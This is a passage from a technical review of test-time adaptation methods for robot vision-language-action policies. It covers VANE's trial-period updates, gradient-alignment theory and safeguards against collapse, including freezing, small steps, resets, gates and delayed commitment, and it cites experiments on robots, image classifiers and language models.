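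The auxiliary task is to predict the visual features of the image eight steps later. A frozen video encoder, V-JEPA 2, computes the target features, so the policy cannot reduce the loss by making them constant.

If an updated prompt took control immediately, it would influence the very images that should reveal whether it is any good. VANE avoids this with a trial period:

1. The program watches for sudden changes in which parts of the input the policy attends to, which often happen when the gripper touches or lifts an object.
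2. It then copies the prompt bank and takes one gradient step on the copy.
3. The old prompts continue to control the robot.
4. Over the next four usable predictions, the program compares the errors of the old and new prompts on the same images.
5. It adopts the new prompts only if they predict the most relevant image regions better on average and in at least three of the four cases, without doing worse on the image as a whole.

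In a test with a single prompt, the program accepted only 19.4% of the proposed updates. The success rate was 69.0%, compared with 67.3% when it accepted every update and 67.5% without any updates.

Ji and colleagues tested every combination of auxiliary task, prompt type and update method. "Offline" means training on recordings beforehand, as in TTT-VLA, and "online" means accepting an update whenever a target arrives. The numbers are average success rates in percent.

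| Robot | Auxiliary task | Prompts | No updates | Offline | Online | Tested before use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WidowX | Robot state | One | 64.3 | 63.9 | 64.7 | 65.9 |
| WidowX | Robot state | Bank | 67.5 | 68.1 | 67.8 | 68.8 |
| WidowX | Future features | One | 67.5 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 69.0 |
| WidowX | Future features | Bank | 70.7 | 69.4 | 70.3 | 71.2 |
| Google Robot | Robot state | One | 73.6 | 70.7 | 74.0 | 74.0 |
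| Google Robot | Robot state | Bank | 72.3 | 71.7 | 71.6 | 71.7 |
| Google Robot | Future features | One | 64.2 | 64.6 | 64.7 | 65.3 |
| Google Robot | Future features | Bank | 70.1 | 70.2 | 70.5 | 70.4 |

The paper's headline gain of 3.2 points on WidowX is the difference between the full method, at 71.2%, and a single prompt trained offline, at 68.0%. But the policy with the prompt bank scored 70.7% without any updates, so adaptation added only 0.5 points. On Google Robot, the updates added 0.3 points, and the full method scored lower than the simpler policy with one state-grounded prompt. Predicting future features did worse than state grounding in all eight comparisons on that robot.

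Across the eight rows, tested updates raised success by less than one point on average. Some of this gain may be chance, because the random noise in action generation differed between runs. The updates are also tiny. In the single-prompt test, the program adopted about 120 per evaluation, each changing a prompt value by roughly 0.0000001. Together they could shift a value by about 0.00001, while the prompts began training with values of around 0.02. Such a small change is unlikely to have altered many decisions.

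The same table also reports a retest of TTT-VLA's approach on another policy. Updating a single state-grounded prompt offline lowered the success rate by 0.4 points on WidowX and 2.9 points on Google Robot, whereas Zhang and colleagues had measured gains on both.

### Comparing the three methods

| | SALT | TTT-VLA | VANE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training signal | Unexecuted rest of the previous plan | Measured position of hand and gripper | Visual features eight steps later |
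| What changes | 2,560 or 24,576 attention factors | One latent prompt | Bank of eight latent prompts |
| When it learns | During the episode | Before the test, from recorded runs | During operation |
| Main safeguard | Narrow limits and a reset after each episode | Large batches and a fixed number of steps | Trial on later images |
| Special training needed | None | Joint training with state grounding | Joint training with feature prediction |
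| Gain from updates alone | 7.3 to 9.3 points | 1.5 to 3.9 points | 0.3 to 0.5 points |

The gains were measured on different tests, so they cannot be used to rank the methods. SALT had more performance to recover because its tests severely disrupted a policy that had been working normally. It also trains on actions, which the robot must get right to succeed, while the other two methods improve a prediction and rely on the action-generating part of the policy to benefit from it.

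The safeguards also protect against different mistakes. SALT's narrow limits restrict the damage any update can do, but SALT has no test for a bad target. VANE tests each proposal, but only for prediction error, so it would accept an update that improves the predictions but worsens the grasp.

In *Test-Time Training for Visual Foresight Vision-Language-Action Models*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) use a VLA that predicts a future image before it acts. The model learns by comparing its prediction with the real image once it arrives. As another safeguard, it skips updates when several sampled actions disagree, because the error may then come from a poor action instead of a poor prediction. On LIBERO-Plus, adaptation raised average success from 49.3% to 52.1% for a policy that had already trained on the benchmark's disturbances, but only from 39.8% to 40.3% for one that had not. *WorldAgen*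 (2026) also learns from observed outcomes, but it first tries exploratory actions in the new environment.

*On-the-Fly VLA Adaptation via Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) and similar methods learn instead from a reward based on a separate model's estimate of task progress. Knowing which attempts succeeded is also useful. *Juno* (2026) trains its policy only on successful attempts, but trains its world model on all recorded transitions, since a failed movement still shows what the action did.

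Hiratsuka, Yamamori and Morimoto (2026), in *Verify, Act, Distill*, used such a filter to improve a partly trained SmolVLA, which initially succeeded in 54.1% of attempts on undisturbed LIBERO tasks. After ten practice episodes per task, training on the policy's own successful attempts raised this to 63.7%. When a separately trained verifier also helped to choose actions during practice, success reached 70.6%. These results suggest that a policy can learn from its own actions if a person or reliable sensor identifies the successful attempts, although the conditions differ from those in Lee and colleagues' self-training control.

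## When the auxiliary gradient preserves the task and when it damages control

Most of these methods change a policy by reducing its error on an auxiliary task, such as predicting an action or a future feature. Whether this also improves the robot's behaviour depends on how the auxiliary gradient aligns with the control gradient. Sun and colleagues derived the condition for image classifiers, but it is harder to apply to a policy, partly because nobody can measure the control gradient without rewards.

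### The basic condition

Let θ be the weights that the program updates, J the task loss (low when the policy earns high returns) and L the auxiliary loss. An update replaces θ with θ − η∇L, where η is the step size. If the step is small, the task loss becomes approximately:

J(θ − η∇L) ≈ J(θ) − η⟨∇J, ∇L⟩

The inner product ⟨∇J, ∇L⟩ multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and sums the results. The update lowers the task loss if the sum is positive and raises it if the sum is negative.

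A step on the auxiliary loss can lower the task loss even when the two gradients have opposite signs on some weights. Suppose the task gradient is ∇J = (2, 1) and the auxiliary gradient is ∇L = (1, −1). Their signs differ on the second weight, but their inner product is 2 − 1 = 1, so a step of size 0.1 along −∇L lowers the task loss by about 0.1.

Sun and colleagues turned this into a theorem. It assumes that the main loss is convex in the weights and β-smooth, which means that its gradient changes by at most β times the distance the weights move. It also assumes that neither gradient is ever longer than some number G. If the inner product on an example exceeds a positive number ε, then one step of size η = ε/(βG²) is guaranteed to lower the main loss on that example. The argument rests on a bound that holds for any smooth loss:

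J(θ − η∇L) ≤ J(θ) − η⟨∇J, ∇L⟩ + ½βη²‖∇L‖²

At the theorem's step size, the middle term lowers the loss by more than ε²/(βG²), and the last term adds back at most half of that.

In a small linear network with one shared layer and two heads, the inner product of the main and auxiliary gradients is the product of four numbers: the main task's error, the auxiliary task's error, the overlap between the two heads' weights, and the squared length of the input. An auxiliary update therefore helps the main task if both predictions are wrong in the same direction and both heads use the features in a similar way. If the heads use entirely different features, the overlap is zero and the update leaves the main prediction unchanged.

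Deep networks do not meet the theorem's assumptions, but the pattern held in Sun and colleagues' image experiments. Across 75 test sets, the correlation between the average inner product and the improvement from test-time training was 0.93 for the standard version and 0.89 for the online version.

*Test-Time Training with Masked Autoencoders* (2022), a follow-up that Sun co-wrote, calls this theory "evasive". The theory replaces one unknown, the test distribution, with another, an auxiliary task whose gradients agree with the main task's. The theorem explains success or failure afterwards, but doesn't show how to find such a task.

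### Why the theorem does not cover control

The bound above requires only smoothness, so it can apply to a single step even though a policy network's loss is not convex. But β is unknown for a deep network and may be very large, so the safe step size could be tiny. The theorem also covers only one step, and gradients that agree before a step can conflict after it.

The condition is also impossible to check on a deployed robot, which has no rewards to compute ∇J from. Sun and colleagues could measure agreement because they had labels for their test images, and researchers could do something similar with rewards in a simulator. Hansen and colleagues assume this agreement for PAD but do not measure it.

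The theorem also treats each example as fixed. But a policy's return depends on every state it visits, and an update changes which states it visits. A slightly better action now can still lead to states where the adapted encoder works badly. *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation For Robot Policies* (Alfarra, Mazzaglia et al., 2026) found that Tent, a standard method for adapting image classifiers, was ineffective on simulated walking robots without cameras.

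### A glow that cancels out

The brightness example can show an update helping at first and then doing damage. In that example, dim light halved the reading from an object at position x, the encoder multiplied the reading by w, and the policy tried to move the object to 0. Now add a constant glow to the dim light:

o = 0.5x + 0.3

The inverse model uses only the difference between two features, w(o′ − o) = 0.5w(x′ − x), so the glow cancels out. The auxiliary loss is zero at w = 2, as before, because the encoder has restored the original gain. But the feature is now x + 0.6 instead of x, so the action is −x − 0.6 and the object stops at −0.6 instead of 0. Adding an adjustable offset to the encoder would not help, because the offset would also cancel and its gradient would always be zero.

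Suppose that somebody puts the object back at x = 1 before every move. As the updates raise w, the results are:

| w | Auxiliary loss | Final position | Auxiliary and task gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.160 | 0.20 | Same sign |
| 1.25 | 0.141 | 0.00 | Task gradient is zero |
| 1.50 | 0.090 | −0.20 | Opposite signs |
| 1.75 | 0.031 | −0.40 | Opposite signs |
| 2.00 | 0.000 | −0.60 | Auxiliary gradient is zero |

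Until w reaches 1.25, each update brings the object closer to its target. After that, the auxiliary loss keeps falling, but the object stops farther from the target with each update. By the end of adaptation, it misses by three times as much as it did before. The auxiliary loss can't be used to identify 1.25 as the stopping point, and the best value of w varies with the starting position. From x = 2, the best value is 1.54, and full adaptation leaves the object 0.6 from its target, down from 0.7 before adaptation.

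### An auxiliary head that absorbs the correction

The original example also kept the inverse model fixed. Now remove the glow and let the inverse model learn too. It multiplies the change in the feature by its own weight v, which starts at 1:

L = (v · w(o′ − o) − a)²

In the dim light, o′ − o is half the action, so the loss is zero whenever vw = 2. The encoder could make the whole correction (w = 2, v = 1), or the inverse model could (w = 1, v = 2), but gradient descent splits it between them. The gradient for w is proportional to v and the gradient for v is proportional to w, so under small steps w² − v² stays constant. Both weights start at 1, so they stay equal and stop at √2, about 1.41.

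The auxiliary loss is then zero, but adaptation has only partly repaired the policy. An object that starts at x = 2 stops at 0.59, compared with 1 before adaptation and 0 with a fixed inverse model. If the inverse model learns ten times as fast as the encoder, w ends at only 1.11 and the object stops at 0.89.

PAD updates both the encoder and the auxiliary head, but freezing the head made little difference in Hansen and colleagues' tests. It lowered the walker's walking score slightly and the cartpole swing-up score by 7 points, and raised the walker's standing score by 5. Updating the forward model did much more harm in MoVie, often making the policy worse than no adaptation. A head probably absorbs more of the correction when it can more easily compensate for the particular visual change.

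### PAD in the original scene and over long episodes

If the two tasks' gradients often conflicted, PAD should hurt performance even in the original scene, where there is nothing to correct, and the harm should grow over time. Hansen and colleagues tested both predictions. The table gives average returns with the updates off and on, first in the original scene and then in recoloured scenes with episodes ten times the usual length.

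| Task | Original scene, off | Original scene, on | Long episodes, off | Long episodes, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walk | 911 | 895 | 3,830 | 5,505 |
| Walker, stand | 966 | 956 | 7,832 | 8,566 |
| Cartpole, swing up | 849 | 845 | 6,528 | 7,093 |
| Cartpole, balance | 982 | 979 | 7,746 | 7,670 |
| Ball in cup | 919 | 910 | – | – |
| Finger, spin | 928 | 927 | 7,249 | 7,496 |
| Finger, turn | 462 | 455 | – | – |
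| Cheetah, run | 384 | 380 | 1,117 | 1,208 |
| Reacher | 390 | 365 | 1,788 | 2,152 |

PAD's updates probably reduce performance slightly when the scene has not changed. Scores in the original scene fell on all nine tasks, which is very unlikely to be chance. Hansen and colleagues describe performance there as virtually unchanged, and the drops are small, averaging nine points, with most well within the variation between training runs. Under new colours, the updates raised scores by 43 points on average, so leaving PAD on would be worthwhile if at least about one deployment in six involved such a change.

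In the long episodes, PAD improved the score on six of the seven tasks. On the walker, it made about 2,500 updates per episode and raised the walking score by 44%, compared with 15% in episodes of normal length. The gain rose from 6% to 20% on Reacher, but fell from 31% to 8% on the cheetah and from 6% to 3% on finger spin.

Hansen and colleagues suggest that PAD remains stable because it keeps minimizing a loss that the network minimized during joint training, when both tasks were compatible. The long episodes are good evidence against rapid drift on these tasks, but they don't rule out slower damage or damage in other settings. Chattopadhyay and colleagues' navigation agents, which adapted for far longer, got much worse even with a working camera.

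### What has to hold for the updates to help

PAD needs joint training before deployment, but joint training does not ensure that the two tasks' gradients agree. In *T3R*, Truong, Lazovik and Degeler (2026) measured this agreement in graph neural networks, which process data arranged as nodes and connections. They trained a network to predict the next state of a water-pipe system, adding each of 12 auxiliary tasks in turn. During training they computed the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. They then took one adaptation step on data from a different pipe system.

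For nine of the 12 auxiliary tasks, the cosine was within 0.01 of zero. The best-aligned task, filling in hidden values at the nodes, had a cosine of 0.12, and its update cut the main task's error by 31%. Two others had cosines slightly above 0.01 and cut the error by 4% and 6%. The task with the most negative cosine, −0.009, increased the error by 6%. Between these extremes, the cosine was a poor predictor, since one task with a cosine of 0.008 increased the error by 5% and another with a cosine of almost exactly zero reduced it by 5%. Clear agreement during training therefore seems to be a good sign that the update will help the main task, although this is a single experiment on two small datasets.

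Joint training can even create conflicts between the tasks. *CTA* (2025) avoids them by training two image encoders separately, one for each task. It then freezes the main-task encoder and trains the auxiliary one to produce similar features. *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (2023) observes that finding a well-aligned task "has been an art", and learns the auxiliary task from data instead. An inner loop adapts the network to each training example without its label, and an outer loop uses the labels to adjust the auxiliary task so that this adaptation improves the main prediction. For a policy, rewards from a simulator could in principle take the place of the labels.

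The auxiliary task must also depend on the features that the policy needs. Liu, Kothari and colleagues, in *TTT++* (2021), calculated what happens to a classifier if adaptation goes so far that the features contain only what the auxiliary task requires. They assume that the network solved both tasks perfectly in training and that the new features match the training features. The main task's accuracy is then:

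accuracy = Σ P(s) Σ P(m | s)²

Suppose the main task has two classes. If the auxiliary label points to the correct one 90% of the time, accuracy is 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%. At 70% it falls to 58%, and at 50% the features are no better than chance. When the auxiliary label is a robot arm's last action, for example, it may reveal almost nothing about where the arm's target is. These figures describe a worst case that PAD's short episodes are unlikely to reach, but the inverse dynamics updates that ruined agents in CRLMaze may have come closer to it.

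The visual change must also be small enough for the auxiliary head's errors to remain a useful training signal. Liu and colleagues tested this with points on a plane that form two interlocking crescents. The main task was to tell which crescent a point belonged to, and the auxiliary task was to tell which side of a dividing line it was on. They shifted and rotated the points in 150 set-ups. Ordinary test-time training worked well after mild changes but deteriorated quickly as the changes grew. In one severe case, it moved the boundary between the classes further from the correct position. The auxiliary head had learned from features in one region, but the new features lay in another, where reducing its error no longer separated the crescents. Yoneda and colleagues gave a similar explanation for why their dynamics loss did damage when used alone.

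Some fixed reference is also necessary to correct errors that the auxiliary loss does not register, such as the glow. TTT++ stores the mean μ and covariance Σ of the training features and adds a penalty when the new features' mean μ′ and covariance Σ′ differ:

L_f = ‖μ − μ′‖² + ‖Σ − Σ′‖²

In the severe crescent case, the full method raised accuracy from 50% to 93%. This is an early, simple version of the feature matching in ILA and RePo. It would expose the glow, provided the object's average starting position was the same as in training.

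Finally, an inverse dynamics model can learn something useful only if the robot moves enough and in varied ways. Variety also matters for the fixed reference, because a program cannot estimate an average from a few similar images. When Liu and colleagues tested TTT++ on images with heavy fog, its error rate was 40.3% with feature statistics estimated from 64 images and 36.0% with 1,024. Those images were independent photographs, which vary far more than consecutive frames from a robot's camera.

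### How a bad update produces bad data

The brightness example, with the dim light but without the glow, also shows how a policy can get stuck. Suppose a bad update reduces the encoder's weight w from 1 to 0.1. The policy now hardly moves the object, so the next correction is more than 50 times smaller than at w = 1. With the same step size, and with the object put back at x = 2 each time, the encoder needs 23 updates to return to 1, while the original repair from 1 to 2 took five. If w reaches exactly 0, the object never moves, the auxiliary loss is zero and adaptation stops permanently.

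*Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training* (Luo, Li and Ghanem, 2026) isolated this kind of feedback in language models. The models wrote text in chunks of 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and took a gradient step on each chunk before writing the next. Each run began with 8,192 tokens from a real book and continued to about 131,000 tokens in total. Luo and colleagues regularly measured how well the model predicted human-written passages that it had not trained on. For comparison, they also ran the same models but discarded every update on generated text.

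Keeping the updates raised the loss on human-written text by 3.01 nats per token in the smallest model, 6.00 in the middle one and 0.40 in the largest. An increase of 3.01 nats, a unit of log probability, means that the typical probability of the correct next token fell by a factor of about 20. Early in the runs, models that kept their updates performed about as well as those that discarded them, so a short test would have missed the problem. A few runs accounted for most of the large failures.

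To find the cause, Luo and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model write the text while a separate copy learned from it. The learning copy still trained on generated text after every chunk, but its updates no longer affected the text it trained on next. This removed more than 98% of the damage in both models they tested, so training on generated text was mostly harmless unless the learning model had also written it.

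Text from outside the loop also helped. Luo and colleagues replaced some of the 105 generated chunks with real text, spaced evenly through the run:

| Real chunks out of 105 | Damage remaining |
|---|---|
| 5 | 87% |
| 11 | 37% |
| 21 | 7% |
| 33 | 6% |
| 33, grouped in bursts | 60% |

The last row shows that timing matters as well as quantity, because the grouped chunks left longer stretches in which the model trained only on its own text.

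A robot that adapts with PAD has one advantage over these language models, which produce both the inputs and the correct answers when they train on their own text. The robot's policy influences which images come next, but the recorded action is always the one the robot took, however bad, and the physical world determines what that action does. PAD's training data can therefore become monotonous or uninformative, but its labels don't become false. SALT is closer to the language models, because after the first degraded image its training targets are plans that the adapted policy made.

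Training on self-made labels can cause collapse even if the model has no influence on its inputs. Many methods for image classifiers use a "student" network that learns to match the predictions of a "teacher". The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's:

teacher ← 0.999 · teacher + 0.001 · student

The slow average is supposed to keep the teacher reliable, but the original weights make up only 37% of it after 1,000 updates and less than 1% after 5,000. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (Sójka, Masana and colleagues, 2026) compared this teacher with one whose weights never change, using two common training losses on corrupted photographs. The unadapted classifier scored 18.0%.

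| Loss and teacher | Accuracy, one pass | Accuracy over 20 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Matching predictions, moving teacher | 27.3% | 7.9% |
| Matching predictions, frozen teacher | 28.8% | 31.3% |
| Contrastive, moving teacher | 35.5% | 22.1% |
| Contrastive, frozen teacher | 35.4% | 36.9% |

After one pass, the two kinds of teacher look almost equally good. In one test, an even slower teacher did better than the frozen one over 20 passes but much worse over 100, so slowing the teacher down only delayed the problem.

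Long adaptation does not always end in collapse. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) ran three methods on a stream of 256 batches that cycled through six kinds of image corruption, without resetting the weights. None declined steadily. Tent's accuracy on noisy images rose from 74.4% to 76.4% when the same noise returned 160 batches later. But in experiments by Sójka and colleagues, accuracy started to fall only after two or three passes through the data, so the 256-batch stream may have been too short to reveal a slow decline.

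### What each safeguard prevents

Freezing the prediction network keeps it from making a correction that the encoder should make. It also gives the encoder a fixed target, which is why the frozen teacher works. Freezing does not help with errors that the auxiliary loss ignores. In the glow example, the inverse model was frozen throughout, and the object still ended up in the wrong place.

Small steps prevent overshooting. According to the smoothness bound, an update is sure to lower the task loss if the gradients agree and

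η < 2⟨∇J, ∇L⟩ / (β‖∇L‖²)

If the inner product is negative, no positive step size satisfies this. Smaller steps then only slow the damage down.

A lower learning rate can prevent most of the damage from adaptation while keeping most of the benefit. Luo and colleagues adapted another language model, Qwen3-4B, at two learning rates. At 0.0001, training on real text lowered the loss by 0.168 nats, while training on the model's own text raised it by 1.231 nats. At 0.00001, real text still lowered the loss by 0.139 nats, about four fifths as much, and the damage from the model's own text was too small to distinguish from zero.

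The number of steps matters as well as their size. On unfamiliar pipe systems, the average error of Truong and colleagues' method fell from 0.152 to 0.145 after one step, but rose to 0.196 after 40. The total distance the weights move, however, predicts damage poorly. In Luo and colleagues' tests, the model that learned from a frozen writer moved 60% further from its starting weights than the model in the closed loop, yet showed almost none of the damage.

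Resets limit how long errors can accumulate, but they also erase useful changes. Hansen and colleagues' standard PAD averaged 532 over the nine recoloured tasks, compared with 489 without updates. A version that restored the weights after every step averaged 497, keeping less than a fifth of the gain. When Luo and colleagues reset the smallest model every eight chunks, the damage fell from 3.01 to 0.18 nats, but the same schedule kept only 44% of the benefit of learning from real text. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, object that fixed schedules don't account for whether the model is close to collapse. Their method estimates this risk and resets only part of the network. For a robot, the end of an episode is a convenient time for a full reset, but a robot that works in one altered room for months would then have to relearn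 the same correction in every episode.

A gate prevents unnecessary updates. It could avoid most of PAD's small performance loss in unchanged scenes and would save computing time, the main benefit of SALT's gate. Sun and colleagues tried a simple gate for image classifiers, which skips an update when the auxiliary loss is below a threshold. About 80% of test images fell below it, and skipping them made little difference because most of the wrong predictions were among the other 20%. They describe this result as preliminary. A gate also does not check whether an update is in the right direction. If a robot's gripper slips, the auxiliary loss may rise sharply and open the gate, even though the encoder is working correctly.

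Delayed commitment keeps an untested update from controlling the robot. The trial period in Ji and colleagues' VANE should catch updates that fit only one unusual moment, but it measures prediction error, not task success. In the glow example, every increase in w up to 2 also lowers the auxiliary loss on later moves, so all of the updates would pass such a trial, including those beyond 1.25 that push the object away from its target.

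Luo and colleagues' version of delayed commitment is stricter because it tests each update on separate human-written text. It left a gap of only 0.07 nats in the smallest model and none in the middle one, and both could still learn from real text. The test works well because predicting human-written text is the language model's actual task. For a robot, the equivalent would be a few trial runs in which a person or a sensor records whether the task succeeded, but that record is a form of reward, which these methods are meant to do without.
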